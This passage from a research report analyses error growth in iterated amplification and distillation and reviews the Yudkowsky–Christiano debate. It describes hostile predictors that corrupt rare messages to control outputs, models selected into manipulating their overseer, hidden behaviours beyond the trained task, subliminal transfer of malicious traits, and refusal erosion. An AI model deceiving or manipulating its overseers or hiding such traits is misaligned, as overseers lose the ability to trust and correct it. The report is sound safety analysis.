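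H may also ask subquestions that are rare or missing in training. For the toy tasks, the experimenters chose their questions so that any subquestion of a likely question was also reasonably likely. On real problems, designers would start with the questions people care about and have to add their subquestions, the subquestions of those, and so on. Suppose the model is wrong on 0.1% of its training questions, but all the mistakes fall within the 1% that H happens to need. Then 10% of the answers H gets are wrong, even though the average error rate is only 0.1%.

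### Bounds from imitation learning

Imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert, has the same problem with unfamiliar situations. If a car learns from recordings of a good driver, its data show the road from the middle of the lane. Once the car drifts towards the edge, it encounters views that are missing from its data, makes worse mistakes and drifts further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how small errors can compound when a learner imitates an expert. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters, it can take up to T²ε extra bad steps on average over T steps. This is because the chance of a slip is at most Tε, and one slip can ruin up to T steps. Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. With T = 100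 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an average of 10 extra bad steps out of 100.

Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and adds those answers to the training data. If ε is now the error in those situations, the learner takes at most uTε extra bad steps on average, where u is the most extra bad steps that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give 0.1 bad steps instead of 10. But if the expert can't recover from the learner's mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

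In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain copying can also achieve linear growth. This result requires the logarithmic loss that language models ordinarily train with, a deterministic expert, one network for all steps, and a class of models that includes the expert. If the total reward has a fixed range, as when a proof is either right or wrong, their bound doesn't depend on the number of steps. If the expert acts at random, growth can still be quadratic. These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, who take the error per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues bound what a learner achieves from a given number of demonstrations.

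The requirement that the learner can represent the expert matters a lot here. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without it, ordinary next-token training can end up with a squared distance from the target about T times that of the best model available. No objective that adds up losses token by token avoids a factor proportional to T in every case. Another estimator does avoid it, but is impractical to compute. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives lower bounds under which errors grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the learner sees arbitrarily long demonstrations.

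An amplified teacher most closely resembles an expert that makes mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that at each step the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution otherwise. The goal is for the learner to do as well as the good policy. If the learner has only recordings of the expert, the number of demonstrations it needs over T steps grows roughly like 1/(1 − η)^T, a factor of about 38,000 for 10% noise and 100 steps. If it can also query the noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, polynomial growth is enough. In an experiment on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, an interactive method of this kind clearly beat plain copying.

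These bounds apply most directly to a single distillation step. The model writes its answer token by token, so T is the length of the answer and the bounds help to estimate δ. They don't describe growth from round to round, because they assume a fixed expert. In iterated amplification the expert contains the previous model, and a student that copied the expert perfectly would have zero imitation error but keep all of the expert's mistakes. Those mistakes also aren't random noise with a known distribution, as they are in the main results of Sriraman and colleagues.

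DAgger's remedy partly applies here, since developers can collect the subquestions that come up during amplification and train on them. The counterpart of u is how well H recovers from a bad subanswer.

### Bounds from policy iteration

Policy iteration is a closer relative of the loop as a whole. It alternates between estimating how good the current policy is in each state and switching to the actions that look best according to those estimates. The goal is to maximise total future reward, with a reward t steps ahead counting for only γ^t of its face value. Suppose each round's estimates are off by at most ε in every state. In the long run, the resulting policy then falls short of the best one by at most

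$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

At γ = 0.9 this is 180ε. Value iteration, a related method, has the same bound, and its errors show where the 180 comes from. The error in the estimated values satisfies e_{n+1} ≤ γ·e_n + ε, the simple recursion with gain γ, so it settles at no more than ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε. Choosing actions by these slightly wrong values can then lower the value achieved by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) = 18 times that error, which gives 180ε.

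*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) showed that value iteration can come arbitrarily close to this factor, as was already known for policy iteration. In its example, an agent stands on a line of numbered states and should always move down. The procedure begins with perfect values, but in every round errors of size ε appear in two neighbouring states, one place further along than before. The errors are just large enough to make staying put look as good as moving, and an agent that stays is penalised forever. Scherrer and Lesner also found that cycling through all the policies produced so far, instead of using only the latest one, cuts the bound to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε at γ = 0.9.

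Policy iteration is an established case of a learning loop that stays within a fixed distance of its goal despite errors in every round, but the assumptions behind that result mostly fail for iterated amplification. The gain in policy iteration is below 1 because of discounting. Nothing in iterated amplification discounts a subanswer, so a wrong fact at the bottom of H's tree can count in full at the top. Policy iteration also receives a real reward in every round, which iterated amplification does not. Finally, the bound requires ε to hold in every state, while developers usually measure distillation error as an average.

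Even without discounting, a game that ends within d moves would add only about ε of error per move, however many moves are available at each turn, because if every value is off by at most ε, the highest of them is too. In the tree of answers, e(d) is the probability of being wrong. For all-or-nothing questions, these probabilities add up over k subanswers, which produces a gain of k. H can avoid this gain on questions with numerical answers by averaging. If ten estimates of the same cost are each within 5% of the truth, their average is too. Adding up the costs of ten different items doesn't multiply the percentage error either, provided that all the costs are positive.

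### Repeated distillation without amplification

If we remove H and the subquestions, each model trains only to reproduce the one before. The error can then fall before it rises, even though a gain of about 1 suggests a steady rise of δ per round. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes curve fitting with a penalty on complicated curves, where each new curve is fitted to the previous curve's predictions and no new information is added. The first few rounds can help by removing noise, but later rounds remove real structure, and eventually the solution collapses to zero. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, noted the same pattern in its image-recognition experiment, where test accuracy rose and then fell.

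The error accumulates because every round shifts the curve in the same direction. With a fixed penalty, each component of the curve keeps the same fraction of its strength in every fit. A component that keeps 90% falls to 35% after ten fits and about 0.5% after fifty. One that keeps 50% falls to 0.1% after ten. Finer structure keeps a smaller fraction, so it disappears first. The iteration is stable and converges, but to a useless fixed point.

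Borup and Andersen (2021) proved in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* that the collapse doesn't happen if the original labels stay in the training data. If a share α of every training target comes from the true labels, the solution never goes to zero, and its limit equals a single ordinary fit with a stronger penalty. Their recursion implies that this penalty is 1/α times the original. With α = 0.1, the component that keeps 90% per fit levels off at 47% of its original strength, and the one that keeps 50% levels off at 9%.

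*Recursive Meta-Distillation* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) gives a more general version of this idea. Each student learns from a mixture of the original teacher, which is the anchor and has weight α, and the previous student, which has weight 1 − α. If students learn the mixture exactly, the distance to the original teacher is multiplied by at most 1 − α each generation. If each generation adds an error ε, Flouro and Chadwick argue, the distance settles within ε/α. Without an anchor, it grows by ε every generation.

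The exact result is proved, but the other two claims need qualifying. The example assumes linear drift, which isn't inevitable because errors in different directions can partly cancel. The claim about inexact training uses KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the errors of two steps can't simply be added. The argument works with total variation distance, which does obey the inequality.

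Their numerical example also overstates the anchor's benefit. Over ten generations, the divergence rises from 0.58 to 1.08 without an anchor and falls to 0.02 with α = 0.3, but only the run without an anchor includes an error, of 0.05 per generation. By their formula, the same error would leave the anchored run's divergence near 0.17. That is still much better than drifting, but the fixed point is the original teacher, so no generation surpasses it.

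Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, model the loss of one particular ability, telling hazardous requests from ordinary ones. They borrow from renormalization, a technique in physics for tracking what survives as a description gets coarser. Each generation loses part of the ability because the student is smaller, and the teacher's influence puts some back. Depending on the balance, there are three outcomes:

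- The ability dies out whatever the first teacher was like.
- It settles at a stable level.
- It survives only if the first teacher exceeds a threshold.

The threshold case has a basin of attraction like the one in the toy rule e_{n+1} = 5e_n², where small errors died out and large ones grew. So far, the data support only the model's description of a single system, in which stricter refusal settings increase safety and reduce helpfulness along a predicted curve. The predictions about many generations are untested. Du and colleagues derive them for students that start with a fixed share of their teacher's ability, and argue that the same three outcomes appear under a wider class of inheritance rules.

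### Whether the overseer is an anchor

H takes part in every round and never learns from the model. For the easiest questions, H is the fixed teacher in these results, because H answers them without help and their training targets contain nothing from earlier models. In the toy tasks, H could also look up basic facts about the problem, such as whether two points in a graph are connected, and always got the correct answer.

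On harder questions, H chooses the subquestions and decides how to combine the results in the same way each time, but every fact in the answer may come from the model. H can't answer these questions independently, so there is no separate answer to mix with the model's. (If the learned stand-in does most of H's work, the method is only as stable as the stand-in.) A consistent method is enough to remove old mistakes from answers to questions of a fixed depth, but not to stop errors growing with depth. It does little against corruption unless H can recognise the bad copies or work without them.

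Suppose developers did have reliable answers for a share α of the questions at every depth. The first recursion would become

$$e(d) \le (1-\alpha)\,k \cdot e(d-1) + \delta.$$

Amplification multiplies the error before the anchor reduces it, so stability requires (1 − α)k to be below 1, whereas any positive α is enough in repeated distillation. This means that more than half of the questions need reliable answers when k = 2, and more than nine in ten when k = 10. A smaller share still helps. With k = 2 and δ = 0.001, setting α to 0.3 lowers the error bound at depth 6 from 12.7% to 2.4%.

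Such answers are available where a computer can check a proof or run a program. They mostly aren't available for judgements such as which transit plan is better, so H has to keep the gain down by catching bad subanswers. If every bad subanswer H misses spoils the result, H must catch more than half of them when k = 2 and more than nine in ten when k = 10.

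## Whether imperfect copies, and groups of copies, keep the overseer's aims

So far this report has counted wrong answers and treated each one as an accident. A copy that agreed with H on 999,999 questions in a million and did serious harm on the last one would have an error rate of only one in a million. Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of iterated amplification rests largely on this difference between having a low error rate and having the right aims, and Christiano answered it point by point.

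### Good people in a machine they don't understand

Yudkowsky began with groups, using the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that if the room understands something the person inside doesn't, the person has no influence over the room and couldn't even get it to include their favourite dish in a restaurant order.

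Suppose the room holds thousands of kind, honest people who each work for one day, pass messages along and never see the overall plan. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The workers' kindness affects only the parts of the work they understand. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell when breaking them would do good.

His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. It has no obvious everyday metaphor, unlike a second derivative, which people can picture as acceleration. Workers who start the day with arithmetic and finish it with algebra might produce the method together, but perhaps only by carrying out steps that none of them can follow, in which case none of them could judge what the result was for.

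Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, and the task is to avoid them. Developers would start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimization, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning people can jointly carry out a harmful search, and that if this happened, amplification would have solved nothing.

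This reply replaces "aligned" with "free of harmful optimization", but a group can also lack that property when all its members have it. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano's offer of $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, eric_langlois describes an easy way this can happen. H asks the copies what each possible action would lead to and how good each outcome would be, then picks the best action. This search over actions will find mistakes in how the copies rate outcomes.

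Suppose the rater badly overrates one plan in a thousand. If H compares ten plans, the chance that at least one is overrated is about 1%. If H compares a thousand, the chance is 63%, and if there is an overrated plan, H will probably choose it. This happens even though the rater is no worse than before and nobody in the tree meant any harm. The gain therefore depends on how H uses the copies. Averaging ten ratings of one plan can reduce the error, while taking the best of a thousand plans magnifies it. eric_langlois expected the alignment error to grow with the capability that amplification adds.

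### How near is near enough

The part of the scheme that interested Yudkowsky most was exact imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person, whereas a system trained to win that person's approval may not be. But real copies are inexact, so he asked how fast the guarantee weakens as copying gets worse, and by what measure a copy counts as "near". He considered three:

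- **Small differences in the output.** Against a clever adversary who chooses where the differences fall, he expected the guarantee to disappear very quickly.
- **The same person, slightly less intelligent.** If developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, most of the guarantee would survive.
- **A copy that a human judge can't tell from the original.** This gives no protection against any fault that the judge can't detect.

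Developers who estimate δ by comparing answers use the first measure, and those who ask H to spot bad answers use the third. Neither test establishes nearness by the second measure, which is the one that would help.

Yudkowsky also gave a numerical example, in which a huge tree of copies exchanges a quadrillion messages and an attacker who corrupts a billion of them can control the result. A hostile predictor then has to shift only a millionth of its probability onto bad messages. If developers sampled 10,000 of its messages, they would have about a 1% chance of finding even one bad message.

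They could instead compare its forecasts with what real people write. But each real message shifts the odds between a hostile predictor and an honest one by only about one part in a million. Reaching odds of a thousand to one would take about seven million messages, or about 19,000 years of work at one day per message. Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions. He thought the mathematics was tricky but not frightening compared with the other problems.

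The example changes how we should read s in the previous section's tree equation, the share of wrong subanswers that spoil H's answer. When mistakes are accidental, s depends on the task and may be small. But a hostile model can choose its mistakes so that nearly all of them spoil H's answer, which pushes s towards 1 while δ stays at one in a million.

Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone is harder than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that beats the master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play scholars can't tell from his. An AI that could faithfully imitate a person for a day would therefore already be very powerful, and developers would have to trust it before the scheme had given them any reason to.

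Christiano agreed that iterated amplification can't rely on perfect imitation. He hopes for copies that make plenty of mistakes but do no harmful optimization, so that being much less capable than H doesn't make them dangerous. His hope depends on the copies doing well on something like the second measure, and a low δ alone wouldn't show that they do.

### X and only X

Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube (property X) and does nothing else. They can easily test for X by running the program and counting the moves, and they can train a system on the score. But the score doesn't measure whether the program does anything else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals. This hidden extra behavior, Y, doesn't affect how well the program solves the cube.

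Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A careless team can train a system on the test for X and stop there, but a careful team must also ensure that the system has only X, and there may be no simple test for that. Exact imitation would avoid the problem because the copy would have only the properties that the person already has, but a copy that merely passes for human could have others.

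Christiano described the cause slightly differently. Training optimizes only for X, he said, but it can produce a system that itself optimizes for Y. He proposed two remedies:

- **Informed oversight.** A smarter overseer judges the model's actions and can see into its reasoning. For example, the model might share its weights with a second system that explains what it is doing.
- **Worst-case training.** Developers look for situations in which the model would behave badly, or for a proof that there are none, or they learn enough about its internals to see why it won't.

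Christiano thought both problems were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible to solve, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

In iterated amplification, the smarter overseer is H with several copies of A_n, and the model under inspection is A_{n+1}. Each inspection therefore relies on the previous one having worked. The overseer's advantage also shrinks as distillation improves, since a perfect A_{n+1} would be as capable as the system that trained it. H could regain some of that advantage by making more calls to A_n during an inspection than during ordinary work.

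Yudkowsky's last demand was for evidence that a person's goodness survives two steps of imperfect copying. If D is the amount of imperfection that developers allow, a D-imitation copies a person, and a DD-imitation copies a group of D-imitations. He also wanted evidence that the group is capable enough to matter while its members' aims still govern what it does, and he wanted a reasonable slowdown, closer to 20-fold than to a millionfold. Christiano was stricter about the slowdown and thought even a tenfold one almost hopeless.

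Yudkowsky and Christiano drew different conclusions from much the same list of problems. Yudkowsky thought the objections meant that the scheme would need an aligned superintelligence before it could start. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but thought that rival approaches faced most of them too. The exchange contained arguments but no experiments.

### Aligned for which tasks

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to the idea that a round could "preserve alignment" at all. He argued that alignment depends on what a system does and what powers it has. A spam filter, for example, is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Let T_n be the tasks that A_n takes on and P_n the policies it can choose from. Armstrong thought developers could probably ensure that an aligned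 A_n has an aligned successor, as long as the successor keeps to the tasks T_n and the policies P_n.

But the method needs A_{n+1} to be aligned on T_{n+1} using P_{n+1}, where the tasks are larger and the range of options is wider. This is also a problem for δ, because measuring it on this round's questions doesn't cover what the model will do in the next round.

Armstrong also doubted that a copy can behave well without seeing the whole situation. A copy driving someone to a meeting has to know whether it may run over a pigeon, which depends on whether the bird is a common city pigeon or the last passenger pigeon. If every copy needs the full context, there is much less reason to split up the work.

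In later rounds, H depends on copies of A_n to summarise information and predict the results of each policy. The copies could steer H towards almost any decision by their choice of words, even if every sentence were true. A bias shared by all the copies would be enough to do this, even if they didn't conspire.

Armstrong's most specific objection is about selection. H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to quickly produce plans that H likes. Armstrong expected a few such rounds to yield a model extremely good at manipulating H.

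We can put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose that 1% of a model's plans are manipulative, and that H is three times as likely to accept a manipulative plan as an honest one. If the next model copies the accepted plans perfectly, the odds of a manipulative plan triple every round:

| Round | Manipulative plans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |

Here δ is zero because distillation makes no mistakes, and the early gain of nearly 3 comes entirely from H's choices. Checking the plans for manipulation helps only if the check is good enough. A flawed check favours models that look honest, and Armstrong thought a corrupted model might look honest more easily than an honest one.

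An H who distrusts the people overseeing later rounds might also deliberately use the copies to manipulate those people, perhaps with good intentions. The next model would then learn to manipulate too.

Armstrong summed up the method as a "random walk in the space of minds", but his own examples suggest faster drift than that, because selection pushes in the same direction every round. After 100 steps of equal size, a walker is typically about 10 steps from the start if the directions are random, and 100 steps away if they are all the same.

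A commenter working with Ought, an organisation developing this approach, replied that people can understand the tasks in the tree, so researchers could inspect it and find where a problem began, although distillation makes this harder. Another pointed out that Christiano relies on corrigibility, not on each copy knowing the right values.

Christiano's list of possible dealbreakers in *Prize for probable problems* overlaps with these objections. Amplification may magnify errors or harmful optimization that nobody can easily control. Some parts of human thinking may be too large to learn safely from a person but impossible to split up safely. Informed oversight might fail even if amplification works.

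In the comments, one reader argued that alignment depends heavily on decisions in extreme situations, where developers can't easily test even the first round. Christiano replied that his main concern was whether the model would stay corrigible in those situations, and he suspected, without much confidence, that worst-case techniques could prevent catastrophic failures. Another reader proposed altering AlphaZero so that the network can influence the calculation that decides who has won, then checking whether training still converges. This would test Armstrong's worry that H could be manipulated, in a setting where the right answer is known.

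### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test part of this dispute directly, by giving a teacher model a trait and checking whether a student picks it up from data that have nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues named the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the basic experiment:

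1. A system prompt (a standing instruction) tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers.
2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt.
4. The experimenters ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names a cat.

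Students sometimes do come to favour cats, but Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it didn't appear in Llama 3.1 at all.

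It also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of replies that mention a wolf, for Qwen2.5 students of wolf-loving teachers at rank 32. The baseline is 8.9%.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

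The student in the bottom row mentions wolves in almost every reply under one prompt and almost never under another. Developers who estimated δ under the second prompt would miss the trait.

They would also miss it if they measured only how well the student does its task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained Qwen students on number sequences from a malicious teacher, and 29.5% of the students' answers to other questions were malicious. A safeguard that penalises movement towards the trait during training cut this to 6.4%. The two groups of students were equally accurate on the number task, so δ for that task would have been the same for both. (In separate runs with animal preferences, the safeguard cost Llama students about four percentage points of accuracy.)

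Their explanation is that each example pushes the student very slightly towards the trait. For each reply by the biased teacher, they subtract its average log probability under neutral prompts from its log probability under the biased prompt. They prove that this difference, averaged over the teacher's replies, equals an average of KL divergences, so the average can't be negative. Whether the student follows the push is an empirical question. For single examples, the size of the difference barely predicted the student's movement towards the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. For groups of examples over 200 training steps, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.85. An overseer who reads the training data one example at a time would therefore have little evidence that the data passes on the trait.

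Transfer was much weaker between different models. When Liu and colleagues trained students on the sequences most strongly associated with the malicious trait, 45% of the students' answers were malicious if teacher and student were both Qwen, but under 1% if they were different models. In iterated amplification, A_{n+1} will often share a starting point with A_n, which favours hidden transfer. Switching to a different base model each round might block bad traits, but would presumably also block good ones that developers hoped would carry over unseen.

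More training data lowers δ as developers usually measure it, but doesn't necessarily remove hidden traits. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that traits can transfer more precisely as the data grow. Filtering by meaning may not help either, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that transfer can survive faithful paraphrasing. The student may also end up with a different trait from the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's known faults could miss. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which covers preferences for 30 colours, students sometimes picked up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own.

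### Hidden traits over many rounds

How much of a hidden fault gets through each round matters for iterated amplification. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students only on the teachers' answers to harmless questions. Llama-2 students absorbed almost none of the damage until the damage to their teacher passed a threshold, and 25% to 32% of it after that. Qwen2.5 students absorbed up to 61%.

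This ratio acts as a gain for distillation alone. At 61% per round, about 8% of the original damage would remain after five rounds. But amplification takes place between distillation steps. If H makes two calls per question and one bad subanswer spoils the result, the combined gain is roughly 2 × 0.61 = 1.22, and the damage grows. König and colleagues measured one round and left open whether the effect accumulates.

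Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of imitations of imitations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 to prefer owls and started a chain from each. Every later model in a chain was a fresh copy of the original Qwen2.5, trained only on number sequences generated by the model before it. The first teachers mentioned owls in every reply to questions about animals. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 replies.

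The gain was below 1, so the trait faded, but the fading slowed. Each generation kept an average of 86% of the previous one's owl mentions between generations one and five, and 93% between five and ten. A trace of the trait in the models' internal activity faded even more slowly, and was still at about 58% of the teacher's level in generation ten. Vo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at a positive level.

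Without the system prompt, the tenth-generation students didn't mention owls in any of 180 replies, although the internal trace was still there. Adding a tenth-generation student's internal shift to the original model, at the strongest setting, made that model mention owls without the prompt in 18.9% of replies on average across the three chains. A δ of zero measured on these questions would have described the students' behaviour correctly, even though the trait was not gone. This evidence is limited to one harmless trait in one small model, and two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because most of their data passed the filter.

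Other traits mostly fade or hold steady too. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on text written by the previous ones. That text could express the trait openly. In the experiments with free-form documents, the trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. When traits did grow under this kind of imitation, the models' writing usually became incoherent.

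Traits grew much more reliably with preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues kept training the same model, each round favouring the latest version's answers over the original model's. Traits then grew over many rounds, and the answers often stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth. Christiano's preferred version of distillation trains on approval, and the 2018 experiments trained one model continuously, so iterated amplification could be closer to this risky setup than to plain imitation. However, the experiment favoured the newest model's habits by design, and H's approval need not favour them.

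Imitation isn't always safe when training continues from the same weights. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that repeatedly training a model on its own initially safe answers, with a harmless cue added for the teacher, can steadily erode its refusals while leaving its mathematical ability intact. Developers are likely to test mathematical ability, and δ measured on it would look fine in every round.

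Christiano's informed oversight would look inside the model for faults like these. The safeguard of Liu and colleagues does this to a small extent, but only for a trait that developers already know about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They train students on several different datasets from the same teacher and look for a change in the weights that all the students share, because the hidden trait appears in every student while the skills learned vary with the dataset. They prove that this can recover the trait, and in experiments with animal preferences they identified and suppressed it with almost no loss of task performance. Animal preferences are easy to find because they show up consistently. The method may not find a fault like that of Yudkowsky's hostile predictor, which affects one message in a million.

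## Reducing errors by voting and by breaking up dangerous inputs

When H relies on ten copies of a model and one bad copy can spoil the answer, each round multiplies the failure probability by about ten. In October 2016 Christiano proposed lowering it again in every round through reliability amplification, which combines several copies so that the group fails less often than one copy would. This method is meant for random failures. For inputs that would make every copy fail at once, he proposed security amplification, which breaks up the input so that no copy has to process the whole dangerous input.

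### Three copies and a vote

In the simplest version, three copies replace one. They discuss the question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then marks every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Suppose one of the three copies is bad. The two good copies approve each other's proposals and reject the bad one, so only its own author approves it. The bad copy can still affect which good proposal is chosen, but that does little harm if both are fine. So the group fails only if at least two copies are bad. If each copy is bad with probability q, independently of the others, the group fails with probability at most 3q² − 2q³, or about 3q² when q is small. A failure probability of 1% falls to about 0.03%. Christiano wrote this as a reduction from ε to order ε² and regarded it as roughly the best case.

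Now let H make ten calls per question as before, with three copies voting on each call:

$$q_{n+1} \approx 10 \cdot 3q_n^2 + \delta = 30q_n^2 + \delta.$$

H's ten calls can't also serve as the voters. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) contrasts a tree of AI agents with the noisy circuits that John von Neumann proved can compute reliably with unreliable parts. In a noisy circuit, each component receives redundant copies of one signal, whereas the branches of an agent tree work on different subtasks, so they can't correct one another. H therefore needs 30 calls per question instead of ten.

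With δ = 0, the threshold is 1/30, or about 3.3%. (Without the small-q approximations it is nearer 3.5%.) A model that starts at 1% goes to 0.3% and then to 0.03%, while one that starts at 5% goes to 7.5% and then to about 17%. With δ above zero, the failure probability settles near δ instead of zero, and the basin of attraction shrinks:

| δ | Settles at | Grows if it starts above |
|---|---|---|
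| 0 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 3.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.61% | 2.7% |
| 0.8% | 1.33% | 2.0% |
| Above 1/120 (0.83%) | Nowhere low | Any level |

Using five voters instead of three would raise the threshold to about 10%, because three of the five would have to be bad for the vote to fail. The error would still settle at nearly the same level, since training adds δ after the vote.

This assumes that two good copies always beat one bad one. Let w be the chance that the bad copy's proposal wins anyway. The group then fails with probability about 3wq + 3q², and the first term dominates when q is small. After ten calls the gain is 30w, so the rounds converge only if w is below about 3.3%. If w is 5%, the gain is 1.5 and errors grow however rare they were at first.

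Christiano proposes repeating the vote, using groups of three as the voters in a larger group. In principle, any advantage for the good copies is then enough. With w = 5%, each layer of voting multiplies the failure probability by 0.15, and two layers (nine copies per call) bring the gain down to about 0.2. But if good copies do only slightly better than chance, with w = 30% instead of a third, each layer multiplies the failure probability by 0.9. H would then need 22 layers, or about 31 billion copies per call, to offset ten calls. The method also assumes that a group judges groups as well as one copy judges copies.

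Distillation by reward is partly protected against occasional overseer errors. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the overseer mistakenly gives a terrible action the maximum reward 1% of the time. This raises the action's average reward by only 0.01, so a model trained to maximise average reward should still avoid it.

### What a vote costs in capability

Voting makes the system slower, and the copies spend some of their time arguing when they could be working on the question. Christiano therefore asked when a developer can alternate the two kinds of step and come out ahead on both capability and reliability. His condition is

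$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

Here, one step of ordinary amplification increases capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure probability by R′. One step of reliability amplification reduces capability by Δ and divides the failure probability by R. The logarithms appear because failure factors multiply while capability gains are assumed to add. The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained.

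Suppose a step of ordinary amplification adds 3 points of capability and multiplies the chance of failure by 10, while a vote removes 2 points and divides the chance of failure by 100. One vote then offsets the added risk from two steps of amplification, so a cycle of two steps and one vote gains 6 − 2 = 4 points with no loss of reliability. If a vote divided the chance of failure by only about 3.2 (the square root of 10), developers would need two votes for every step of amplification, and each cycle would lose 1 point.

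In the best case R is about 1/(3q), so voting helps more as failures get rarer. R is 3.3 at q = 10% and 333 at q = 0.1%. Christiano argued that if voting reduces errors faster than proportionally like this, the combination is almost guaranteed to work from a low enough starting error. If R is fixed, he thought the condition was "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Nobody has measured Δ and Δ′ on a common scale, and it isn't clear that a point of capability would mean the same thing in round 2 and round 20.

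### Answers that copies can agree on

Ordinary fault-tolerant computing runs the same calculation three times and takes the majority result, which works because there is one correct result. But many questions put to H have many acceptable answers. Christiano's example is a model that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies that give good answers can't identify the other good answers as good, voting can't single out the bad one or bring the failure probability below 1%.

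Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. If one of M actions is bad, and the model proposes all M equally often no matter which one is bad, then even unlimited samples give no information about which action to avoid. A selector needs other evidence, such as the result of running a program.

Plain majority voting also helps little when answers rarely match. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of clinical diagnosis with more than 100 possible diseases, where voting improved on the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

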